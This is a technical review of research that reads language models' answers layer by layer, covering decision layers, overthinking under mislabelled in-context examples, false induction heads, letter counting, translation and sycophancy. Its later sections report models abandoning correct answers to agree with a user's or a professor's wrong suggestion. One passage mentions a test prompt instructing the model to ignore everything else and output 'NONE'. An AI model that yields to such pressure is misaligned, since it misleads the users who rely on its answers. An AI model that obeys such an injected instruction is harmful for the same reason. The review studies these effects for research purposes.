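Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tracked the scores of the answer letters through the layers of four instruction-tuned models. They used 100 questions from each of four sets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (science questions that require combining facts), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). They cut every question to four options, so random guessing would average 25 percent correct.

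For each model and question set, they looked for the layer at which the model's eventual answer rises most sharply in the ranking of the four letters. They call it the hard decision layer. Because they chose it by its effect on the eventual answer, whether right or wrong, its accuracy doesn't have the upward bias of a layer picked for scoring highest. Averaged over the four question sets, the results were:

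| Model | Usual decision layer | Before it | From it onwards | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26.0% | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 26.5% | 52.0% | 61.3% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 29.0% | 47.0% | 56.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 35.0% | 50.8% | 56.0% |

The final output did better in 14 of the 16 combinations, by 6.4 points on average over all 16. In the main description of the results, the figures "from it onwards" are averages over the decision layer and all later layers, but in another passage they are the accuracy of the decision layer alone. If they are averages, a single late layer could still have beaten the output in some cases.

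One of the two exceptions is a one-point difference, for Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA. The other is Llama-3.1-8B on SuperGPQA, where accuracy fell from 41 to 32 percent. This is weak evidence because the test had only 100 questions. If the two readouts differed in correctness on 40 of them, the standard error of that nine-point difference would be 6.3 points. After the researchers fine-tuned the model, the order reversed, with accuracy of 31 percent from the decision layer onwards and 40 percent at the end.

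The late layers mattered more when the answer labels were unusual. On QASC, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose only from 70 to 72 percent after the decision layer when the options were labeled with letters, but from 57 to 77 percent when they were labeled with Roman numerals. This fits the finding by Wiegreffe and colleagues that models may select an option before they select the label the prompt asks for.

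Training a separate readout for each depth reduces the risk that low accuracy at an intermediate layer comes from the lens rather than the layer itself. *FunDM* (2026) does this with small scoring heads on a frozen 36-layer model. Averaged over eight multiple-choice benchmarks, heads at layer 20 kept 94 to 95 percent of the full model's accuracy, and heads at layer 16 kept 75 to 76 percent. On MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions, the heads at layer 20 kept only 86 to 88 percent.

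These curves look quite different from those for misleading prompts. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) found in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* that when the context is harmful, accuracy peaks midway through the layers and then drops.

### Facts and common misconceptions

Most of these tests use answer letters, and facts that the model has to write out may develop differently. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow correctly recalled answers, such as "New York City", through the layers. The first token took the most layers to appear, and the second and third appeared much earlier. Once "New" is in place, "York" is easy to predict. An early readout is therefore least reliable at the first token, which decides which answer the model gives.

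TruthfulQA would be the most interesting test because its false answers are common in the training text, so the late layers might well favour a familiar falsehood over the truth. However, work on TruthfulQA usually reports the effect of a method that combines layers, not the accuracy of each layer. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) studied such a method on 15 models and three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and concludes that intermediate layers are neither uniformly more nor uniformly less truthful than the final layer.

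Ranade's examples show why the best layer might vary. One question is what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name. The true answer, that cats can't ask, takes the lead at an intermediate layer, but the final layer switches to catnip. When asked where a certain person was born, a model favours the right answer, Vestfold, most strongly in the earliest layers but ends with Oslo. Such an early lead could be a lucky association, because the earliest layers have done little to combine the question's words.

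Another example seems to have the wrong answer marked as true. The question is whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both made with tequila, and Ranade treats "yes" as the truthful answer. A gin and tonic is made with gin, so the final layers improve the answer when they switch to "not both drinks". Errors in an answer key can make a middle layer look more truthful just as easily as errors in the model can.

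*LLM Microscope* (2025) trains classifiers to predict whether a model's answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset are correct. In all six models tested, classifiers that used lens readings from inner layers consistently did better than those that used only the last layer. The inner-layer readings therefore help to flag answers that are probably wrong, but this doesn't show that an inner layer would have given the right answer instead.

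### Newer models and early exit

A middle layer and the final output can't differ in accuracy by more than the share of questions on which their answers differ. If their answers match on 97 percent of questions, for example, the gap is at most three percentage points. If the answers match less often in newer models, the gap could be larger, with either one more accurate.

Wei and colleagues measured something close to this agreement and combined it with the amount of computation saved. Their score for stopping at layer $l$ of $L$ is

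$$A_l = \tilde{S}_l^{\,\alpha} \left(\frac{L-l}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\tilde{S}_l$ is the similarity between the layer's output and the final one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much similarity counts compared with saved layers. They averaged this score over all the layers before the last:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.47 |
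| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.59 |

The reported trend across generations is downward but not uniform. The Llama models after Llama 2 score lower, while the Qwen models score higher with each generation and gpt-oss-20b scores highest of all. Differences within a single model's development are easier to interpret. As Pythia-12B was trained, its middle layers moved away from its final output. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also begins to resemble its final output at a later layer than the base version does.

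Wei and colleagues also measured how many layers a model could skip on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and found small savings, as they had on MMLU. Llama2-7B could skip 2.1 percent of its layers, Qwen3-8B 0.6 percent and Llama3-8B 0.04 percent. Stopping these models early would save very little, even with information that no real exit rule would have.

A middle layer that agrees with the output can still be wrong, and the accuracies are rough because each comes from 100 prompts. Qwen2-7B scored just 24 percent on MMLU with all its layers, about the level of guessing, so the prompt format may not have suited it. But the results from *The Hard Decision Layer* and *FunDM* suggest that when middle layers and the output disagree on ordinary questions, the output is right more often.

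### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that late layers make answers worse even without misleading context. They gave models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, so guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, did little better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, whatever the word, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

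Linear probes did much better. They recovered the count from the last token of the word with over 80 percent accuracy at most layers, on words outside their training data. Their accuracy stayed below 80 percent at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information is lost between the two tokens, before the late layers can affect it.

Datta and colleagues argue that the late layers then suppress the right count. They applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly and tracked

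$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

This gap grew in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of Qwen2.5-3B's habitual answer by about 30 percent, compared with 7 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen, both attention and the multilayer perceptron contributed to the increase, while in Llama almost all of it came from the final multilayer perceptron.

The gap can grow even if the right answer was never ahead. The researchers selected prompts with wrong final answers, so the gap must end positive. In early layers, a lens typically gives all the numbers very little probability, so the gap starts near zero. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.2 percent at one layer and the right answer, "3", has 0.1 percent. By the last layer they have 50 and 20 percent. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 30 points, but "3" was never ahead and its probability rose 200-fold. To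 show overthinking, the researchers would have to find layers where the right count ranks first.

They also ran a causal test with activation patching. They copied the outputs of single attention heads from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered prompt with a different word, letter or both. If a head helps the model count, copying its output should move the altered run towards the original prompt's count. Copying the output of one head in Qwen2.5-3B's final layer instead weakened the preference for that count by 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two prompts.

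This is evidence that a late component can work against the right answer. But the test included only prompts for which the model already favoured the right count, so it doesn't establish what causes the wrong answers. Datta and colleagues don't estimate the share of errors that late suppression explains. They could do so by disabling the late components and counting how many wrong answers become right. Another test would be to fit a fixed correction for each of the three numbers. If that brought Qwen's accuracy close to that of the probes, its tendency to answer "1" would be mainly a bias towards one label, like Qwen3-0.6B's tendency to answer "YES".

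Larger versions, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and instruction-tuned models reached only around 40 percent. All of these models had to give the number immediately, without spelling out the word first.

### Right word, wrong language

A multilingual model's middle layers sometimes contain the right word in another language even when its final output in the requested language is wrong. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, tested two eight-billion-parameter models, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1-Instruct, on translating 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. For example, a model translating the Spanish word for "cat" into Marathi might have the English word "cat" as its logit-lens readout a few layers before the end, then output a wrong word in Marathi.

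They tracked the last ten layers and counted a word as understood if any layer before the final one produced a correct translation in any language except the source language. If $a_{\text{mid}}$ is the share of words understood in this sense and $a_{\text{final}}$ the share the final output gets right, the share of failures they attribute to translation is

$$\frac{a_{\text{mid}} - a_{\text{final}}}{1 - a_{\text{final}}}$$

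Suppose a model understands 75 of 100 words and translates 35 correctly. Then 40 of its 65 failures, or 62 percent, count as translation failures.

The actual averages were 49.6 percent for Aya-23 and 59.4 percent for Llama-3.1, but the figures varied widely between languages. For Llama-3.1 translating from Spanish into Marathi, the figure was 91.1 percent. For Aya-23 translating from Telugu, the average was only 17.5 percent, because the model usually failed to understand the Telugu word.

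These shares are large, but the middle layers didn't produce better answers to the question. "Cat" is a wrong answer to a request for a Marathi word, even if the concept is right. Someone who stopped the model early would often get English or another widely used language. English made up 48.5 percent of the correct intermediate answers in Llama-3.1 and 30.7 percent in Aya-23. The models switched to the requested language mostly in the last four layers, so successful translations depend on those layers.

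The count is also generous because it accepts a match at any layer in any of 35 languages. Chance matches are less of a problem than with multiple-choice questions, because a random token is unlikely to be a correct translation. But it would be overthinking only if a middle layer had the correct word in the requested language and the output then lost it, and the count doesn't separate these cases from those where the word was correct only in another language.

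The evidence for two separate stages is correlational. Over 90 percent of the correct final translations had also appeared in earlier layers in a language other than the requested one. This would be expected if the model first finds the concept and then translates it, but it doesn't show that the final word depends on the earlier one. The first stage also isn't fully independent of the requested language. With Spanish as the source, Aya-23 found the right concept for 32.9 percentage points more of the words when translating into English than into Amharic.

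Bafna and colleagues repeated the test on four language pairs with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1. Its middle layers encoded the correct meaning of about as many words as the smaller model's did, but its final translations were correct more often, so the gap was smaller.

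## When the prompt contains wrong examples

Halawi and colleagues reported the ten-point gain in GPT-J in the study that brought the idea of overthinking to language models. They asked why a model that can do a task well still repeats the mistakes in its prompt, and at what depth those mistakes override the correct answer.

### The experiment

Each prompt contained up to 40 short labeled texts, followed by one text for the model to label. The 14 datasets cover sentiment, hate speech, and news and other topics, or test whether two sentences mean the same thing or one follows from the other. None mainly tests facts about the world. An answer is correct if it matches the dataset's label, and some labels are matters of convention. For example, in one dataset built to detect hate speech, the allowed answers were "favor" and "against".

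The examples in a prompt were labelled in one of four ways: all correctly, all with permuted labels, all at random, or half correctly and half with permuted labels. Permuting the labels gave each class the label of another class throughout the prompt, so in a news prompt, every business story might be labelled "Science" and every science story "World".

The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, each with new examples and a new permutation, and measured median-calibrated accuracy. They tested eight ordinary language models and three instruction-tuned ones, all released between 2019 and 2023. The largest had 20 billion parameters.

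With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower when the labels were permuted than when they were correct. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with half-correct labels. On datasets with more than two labels, the researchers could also check whether the model was copying the mistakes or getting confused, and they found that it was copying them. After 40 permuted examples, GPT-J gave the label assigned by the permutation about twice as often as it did with no examples.

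### Critical layers

Halawi and colleagues then read the answer at every layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy rose in much the same way with correct examples and wrong (permuted) ones. After a certain depth, it kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones.

They call the layers where this happens critical layers, and locate them by finding where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, this was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It was at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. The tasks are quite different, so the similar depth suggests that the same process occurs in all of them.

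The effect also grows gradually with the number of mistakes. When 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the examples were wrong, GPT-J's curves fell between those for entirely correct and entirely wrong prompts.

### How much accuracy an early answer recovers

For three models, Halawi and colleagues give average accuracies over the 14 datasets with and without the late layers:

| Model | Last layer kept | Permuted labels: full model | Permuted labels: early answer | Correct labels: full model | Correct labels: early answer |
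|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a reported standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 2.1 points. GPT-J's gain of 10.3 points is about five times that error. The gains of 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX could be due to chance.

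The reported errors may be too large, though. An error of 1.5 points is about right for 1,000 prompts on a single dataset, but the error of an average over 14 datasets should be about 0.4. If so, GPT2-XL's gain is probably real too, while GPT-NeoX's is still doubtful. Either way, GPT-J is the only one of the three with a large gain, although most later descriptions of the result would make it seem typical.

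Random guessing would score about 37 percent on average, because six of the datasets have two labels, five have three, and the other three have four, six and 14. GPT-J's final output was therefore no better than guessing when the labels were permuted. Layer 16 was about 11 points better than guessing, so a noisy lens can't explain its advantage.

For all 11 models, an appendix names a layer and counts the datasets on which it beat the full model under permuted labels. The count includes two toy datasets:

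| Model | Last layer kept | Datasets won, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX | 27 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 | 11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-2, instruction-tuned | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 | 13 |
| GPT-NeoX, instruction-tuned | 32 | 11 |

The early answer beat the final answer more often than it lost to it in every model, including the instruction-tuned ones. But the evidence for some individual models is weak. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 11 to 5 about 21 percent of the time, and allowing for the choice of layer would weaken the evidence further.

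Halawi and colleagues describe no rule for choosing these layers and no separate data for it, so they probably picked them from the same curves. The main table uses layer 30 for GPT2-XL and layer 32 for GPT-NeoX, but the appendix uses layers 36 and 27. They stop GPT-NeoX at layer 20 in a preliminary test on prompts with an inserted instruction to ignore everything else and output "NONE".

Llama-2-7B has the strongest record, with its layer 19 beating the full model on all 14 regular datasets and both toy ones. If the two were equally good, the probability of one beating the other on all 16 would be 1 in 32,768. Multiplying by 31 to account for the choice of layer still gives less than one in a thousand. This calculation is rough because some of the datasets resemble each other, but choosing the best layer afterwards is very unlikely to explain the whole result. That choice could still exaggerate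 the advantage, and a count of wins doesn't measure its size.

The researchers also see the Llama result as evidence that overthinking doesn't come from too little training. Llama 2 was the only model they tested that was trained on about as much text as published scaling rules recommend.

Unusually, the layer named for Pythia-6.9B, layer 5, comes before the model's critical layer, so whether the examples were right or wrong had made little difference to the answer by then. Reading the answer from that layer therefore limits the harm from wrong examples, but also the benefit from right ones.

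### When the examples are right

At GPT-J's layer 16, stopping early costs 1.5 points when the examples are correct. Suppose a share $q$ of all prompts contains permuted examples and the rest contain correct ones. Always stopping at layer 16 then changes average accuracy by

$$10.3\,q - 1.5\,(1-q)$$

points, which is positive once $q$ is above about 13 percent. Someone who expects fewer bad prompts than that would do better to run the whole model, at least on these tasks.

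Stopping early also doesn't prevent all of the accuracy loss from wrong examples. Layer 16 scores 64.0 percent with correct examples and 47.7 percent with permuted ones, a drop of 16 points, compared with 28 at the output.

Halawi and colleagues were surprised to find some overthinking even with correct examples. They report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets in every model, and that removing late layers had a net benefit in GPT2-XL. Their table is less favourable for correct examples, with GPT2-XL losing half a point, GPT-J losing 1.5 and GPT-NeoX gaining half a point. GPT2-XL has a net benefit only if the results for correct and wrong examples are added together.

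Both findings can be true, because the table uses later layers than the critical ones for at least some models and many small gains can occur alongside a few large losses. But the average differences are as small as most of those on ordinary questions.

### Heads that copy earlier labels

Each attention layer consists of several heads, each of which independently brings in information from earlier tokens. Halawi and colleagues suspected that heads in late layers were responsible for the wrong answers. They reasoned that a model needs several layers to register whether an example's label fits its text, so only attention in later layers could carry that information to the new question.

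They tested this by removing either the late attention heads or the late multilayer perceptrons and keeping the other. With permuted labels, the results were:

| Model | Full model | Without late heads | Without late perceptrons | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

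In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads alone had almost the full effect of stopping early, while removing the perceptrons did almost nothing. The pattern was the same but weaker in GPT2-XL. Neither removal helped in GPT-NeoX, so the evidence that the late heads do harm comes mainly from GPT-J.

Earlier research had described induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for ones that copy wrong labels in a similar way, which they call false induction heads.

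In the toy dataset Unnatural, the task is to label words as plants, sports or animals. Suppose the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and ends with "beet". A false induction head attends to the label "sport" after each of the other vegetables and raises the score of "sport" as the answer. To do this, it has to attend to labels, favour those of examples in the same class as the new item, and promote the labels it attends to.

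The prefix-matching score measures the first two properties. For a head $h$, a new item $x$ and examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it is

$$PM^h = \sum_{i:\, c(x_i)=c(x)} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i:\, c(x_i)\neq c(x)} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

where $c$ is the true class, $K$ is the number of labels and $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to label $y_i$. If a head gives 60 percent of its attention to the labels after other vegetables and 10 percent to the labels after sports and animals, it scores $0.60 - 0.10/2 = 0.55$. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all three classes scores zero.

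These scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. That is only a correlation, so the researchers took the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores, about 1 percent of its heads, and set their outputs to zero. Zeroing them closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted examples and lowered accuracy with correct examples by only 1.3 points. Stopping at layer 16 closes 42 percent of the gap in average accuracy, so these five heads seem to account for nearly as much of the gap as all the late layers together.

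This result is more convincing than the layer comparisons in one respect. The researchers chose the heads using only the Unnatural dataset and tested them on the 14 other datasets, so chance patterns in the test data couldn't have influenced the choice.

As a control, removing five random heads generally did little to improve accuracy with permuted labels. On one dataset of paraphrases, however, it closed 23 percent of the gap. The control would be stronger with many random sets of heads, drawn from the same late layers as the five chosen heads.

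The averages for the milder kinds of wrong examples are harder to interpret because one dataset can dominate them. With random labels, removing the chosen heads closed 31 percent of the gap on average, while removing random heads widened it by 19 percent. With half-correct labels, removing the chosen heads closed 15 percent of the gap and removing random heads widened it by 17 percent. In both cases, removing random heads widened the gap on one dataset by more than 200 percent, which can easily happen if the gap starts at only a point or so.

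To test whether the five heads promote the labels they attend to, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On Unnatural, the heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

Removing more heads, up to 75, helped further on Unnatural. But the five heads leave about 60 percent of the gap on the other datasets unexplained. Other parts of the model may also copy wrong labels. Setting a head to zero may also do some damage of its own, because later layers never normally receive that value. The researchers suggest replacing each head's output with its average instead.

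### Copying a mistake or following a rule

Labels are permuted the same way in every example, so one could see the prompt as defining a new task in which "Negative" means a favourable review. A model that answers accordingly has learned that task, though it gets every question wrong by the dataset's labels.

Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one set of film reviews to test whether the models treat the labels as arbitrary names. Accuracy still fell in the late layers when the examples were wrong, but answers from the early layers were better than chance only with the original words. They conclude that the models do not just learn a relabelling, and that it matters whether the labels in the examples are true.

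The middle layers' advantage on these reviews seems to depend on labels whose ordinary meaning already gives the answer, though this was a single dataset. A middle layer can use the meaning of "Positive" without any examples. Only the examples could make "A" the right letter for a favourable review, and in this test they indicated the opposite.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a clearer case of an unusual rule. They gave six models sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". All six could learn to answer 7, and they did so more reliably with more examples. Llama-3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

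In Gemma-2-9B, they traced the extra 1 to six attention heads, most of them in the last quarter of the model's 42 layers. They propose that the earlier layers compute the ordinary sum and these heads then add the change picked up from the examples. Each head contributes part of that change. For instance, one raises the score of the next number up, while another raises the scores of all the larger digits.

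With 16 examples, the full model gave the off-by-one answer 86 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the six heads with those from a run on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. They found similar late heads in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

Ye and colleagues argue that the permuted-label prompts have the same structure, in which the model first classifies the text and then applies a change it learned from the examples. On this view, false induction heads help a model follow unfamiliar instructions, and removing them to make the model more truthful could harm its performance on other tasks.

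They have some evidence for this. The same six heads in Gemma also help with a simple letter-shifting cipher and with addition in base eight. In base eight, 13 + 35 is 50, but without these heads the model gives 48, the base-ten sum. If an early readout also gave 48, it would be wrong because it didn't reflect the examples.

The late layers can therefore improve or spoil an answer depending on what the prompt's writer wanted. If someone mislabelled film reviews by accident, the dataset's labels are probably the better standard. Halawi and colleagues similarly argue for studying consistent errors because people often repeat the same mistake. A novice programmer, for example, might use the wrong method name throughout a file.

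### Tests on other models

The logit lens works badly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to repeat the experiment on BLOOM-560M and on GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They show results for SICK, a dataset with three possible answers about whether one sentence follows from another. With wrong examples in the prompt, accuracy peaked at about 40 to 45 percent in an early layer and fell to 33 percent, the level of guessing, at the output. They report that for most models and tasks, some layer was more accurate than the output.

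This makes it unlikely that the original finding was an artefact of the logit lens. But the peak is only 7 to 12 points above guessing, and it is again the highest point of a curve, so luck has probably inflated it.

Wynn and colleagues report the same rise and fall in a newer model, Llama-3-8B, though their detailed curves come from a version with extra training to improve its early answers. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which looks only at final outputs, finds a weaker effect of wrong examples than in GPT-J's worst cases. With the labels reversed on two sets of film reviews, small models gave the reversed label 51.6 and 52.6 percent of the time. With two possible answers, this is close to chance, so the examples confused the models more than they taught them the opposite rule.

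The closest recent follow-up, *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), tested six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families with up to eight billion parameters. In the main task, the model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and must answer "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12 percent in every model. With a balanced mix of labels, it was 51 to 86 percent.

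When one of the eight examples had the label "dog" and came right before the question, accuracy rose from zero to 100 percent. The same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

Liu found what looks like overthinking in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Logit lens readouts from layers 9 to 11 were almost 100 percent accurate even when the answer in every example was "cat", but accuracy fell to zero by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model works out the correct answer and then overrides it.

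This test can't rule out the simpler explanation that the lens favoured "dog" at those layers regardless of the description. All the scored descriptions were of dogs, so such a lens would also score 100 percent. The results with balanced prompts make this more plausible, because accuracy was also about 100 percent in layers 9 to 11 and then fell to 49 percent, even though those examples weren't one-sided.

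Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt cancels any bias in the lens, because both use the same lens and the same target word. This is true of the difference between the prompts, but the claim that the model had found the right answer rests on the 100 percent score itself, where any bias would not cancel. Scoring descriptions of cats at the same layers would settle this, because a lens that simply favoured "dog" would get them wrong.

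Liu's activation patching experiments don't depend on a lens. In Pythia-1B, copying the attention outputs of three layers from a run with balanced examples raised the average probability of "dog" from 4.8 to 43.1 percent, almost the 44.3 percent it had with balanced examples. This is good evidence that the one-sided labels act through attention, as they seem to in GPT-J, but it doesn't show that an earlier layer already encoded "dog" as the answer.

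Copying the outputs of just four heads from the balanced run closed 88 percent of the gap. Removing heads did not help, although it had in GPT-J. Setting the heads that most promoted "cat" to zero left the probability of "dog" near zero and also lowered accuracy with balanced examples. Liu suggests that other heads take over when these are removed.

Liu also questions whether copying by false induction heads is the full explanation. When the examples used a mix of five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave those labels 42 to 67 percent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 percent. Liu argues that heads which copy one misleading label can't explain this, since there was no single label to copy. But a head can attend to several labels, and several heads can copy different ones, so copying would produce roughly this spread over all five.

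None of these follow-ups reports middle-layer answers to prompts with wrong examples for a model above eight billion parameters, and Liu's lens results come from models with only about one billion. The largest model in any of these layer-by-layer tests with wrong examples is still GPT-NeoX, from 2022, and stopping it early gained less than a point.

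## When a user's opinion, an instruction to lie or an image conflicts with the answer

Besides wrong examples, a user's mistaken opinion, an instruction to lie or an image that shows something unexpected can pull a model away from the right answer. Reading a middle layer helps only if the right answer ranks first there. In each of these cases, it could rank first at a middle layer and then fall behind, or it could never rank first.

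### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave MMLU questions to seven models of about 7 billion parameters and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose that option 63.7 percent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

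Some of that agreement is coincidence, because a model guessing at random would choose the user's option 25 percent of the time. Three of the seven models (Pythia 6.9B, OPT 6.7B and Falcon 7B) usually do little better than guessing on MMLU, so they would have answered many questions wrong even without the user's opinion.

A model's agreement with an opinion depended more on whether the opinion was attributed to the user than on the user's claimed expertise. Attributing it to someone else ("they believe") lowered agreement by 5 to 26 points, depending on the model and the claimed level of expertise. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed agreement by about 7 points at most.

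To find where the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and rescaled the scores of the four answer letters. The decision score of option $x$ is

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}$$

where $l_x$ is the option's logit, and $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest logits among the four letters. (The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.) The leading option scores 1 and the last one scores 0. If A, B, C and D have logits of 1, 3, 5 and 2, for example, B gets a decision score of 0.5.

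In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the right option and the user's option had similar average scores, whether or not the user gave an opinion. The scores diverged at layers 16 to 19, with the right option scoring higher when the user gave no opinion and the user's option scoring higher when they did. Wang and colleagues put the turning point at about layer 19 of 32. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shift came at layer 22 of 28.

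The body of the paper reports that when the prompt contained an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer. The abstract calls this a "structural override of learned knowledge", which suggests instead that the right answer was ahead and then lost its lead. The depth of the split fits the body's description better. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that Llama-3.1-8B usually settles on a letter at about layer 18, so the opinion seems to take effect while the model is choosing rather than afterward.

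The averages don't rule out an override on some questions. Suppose that on 30 of 100 questions the right answer leads at layer 17 and then falls behind, while on the other 70 the user's option leads throughout. The user's option would still be ahead on the average curve at every layer. The decision score also doesn't show how strong a preference is, because logits of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same scores as logits of 0, 10, 20 and 30. It would be more informative to count the questions on which the right letter led at some layer and then lost its lead.

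### A causal test at the last layer

Wang and colleagues also ran an activation patching experiment at the layer where the lens's full distribution over the vocabulary differed most, by KL divergence, between prompts with and without the opinion. They used this layer instead of the turning point. It was layer 32 in Llama, its last layer, and layer 27 in Qwen.

This measure will tend to be larger at late layers. If the four letters together have 1 percent of the probability at layer 19, swapping the order of two of them barely changes the distribution, but the same swap changes it a lot once the letters have nearly all of the probability. A late peak is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that sycophancy has a second stage, in which the model's internal representations diverge more deeply.

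Copying Llama's hidden state from a run without the user's opinion into a run with the opinion lowered the model's agreement with the user by 36 percent. Copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47 percent, about the same as when users stated an opinion and claimed some expertise (46 to 49 percent).

By layer 32, however, the model's computation is nearly complete, so copying that state is close to copying the finished answer. The numbers fit this explanation. If the drop is in percentage points, it leaves agreement at about 11 percent, the rate one would expect if the user had given no opinion and the model erred on a third of the questions, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. Repeating the experiment at layers 10, 15 and 20 would help show where the opinion starts to determine the answer.

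### Sycophancy during written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it can also change its mind between one token and the next. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six models on about 3,100 questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and two sets of mathematics problems. They suggested a wrong answer, either as the user's own view or as that of a Stanford professor. For questions the model had answered correctly without a suggestion, these are the shares on which it switched to the suggested answer, for four of the models:

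| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became more sycophantic. These results also depend heavily on wording. The professor influenced Qwen, but Wang and colleagues found that the same model agreed less with an opinion when it came from a third person.

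Feng and colleagues trained a tuned lens for each of the three open-weight models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) and used it to track

$$\Delta L = \text{logit}(t_u) - \text{logit}(t_s)$$

where $t_u$ is the answer the model gave without a suggestion and $t_s$ is the sycophantic answer. A positive value means that the layer favours the model's original answer, which may itself be wrong, so $\Delta L$ measures resistance to the suggestion and not accuracy.

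They first read the layers at the start of the response. With neutral prompts, $\Delta L$ stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose sharply. When the prompt contained a suggestion, the last layer already favoured the suggested answer. The answer tokens had no clear order in the early layers and separated only from the middle layers onwards, much as in Wang and colleagues' results. So neither study gives much evidence that the right answer typically leads in earlier layers and loses its lead in later ones.

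Telling the model to reason step by step weakened its lean towards the suggested answer before it had written anything. But a model told to do this doesn't begin its response with an answer letter, so its scores for the letters at that point show a tendency at most.

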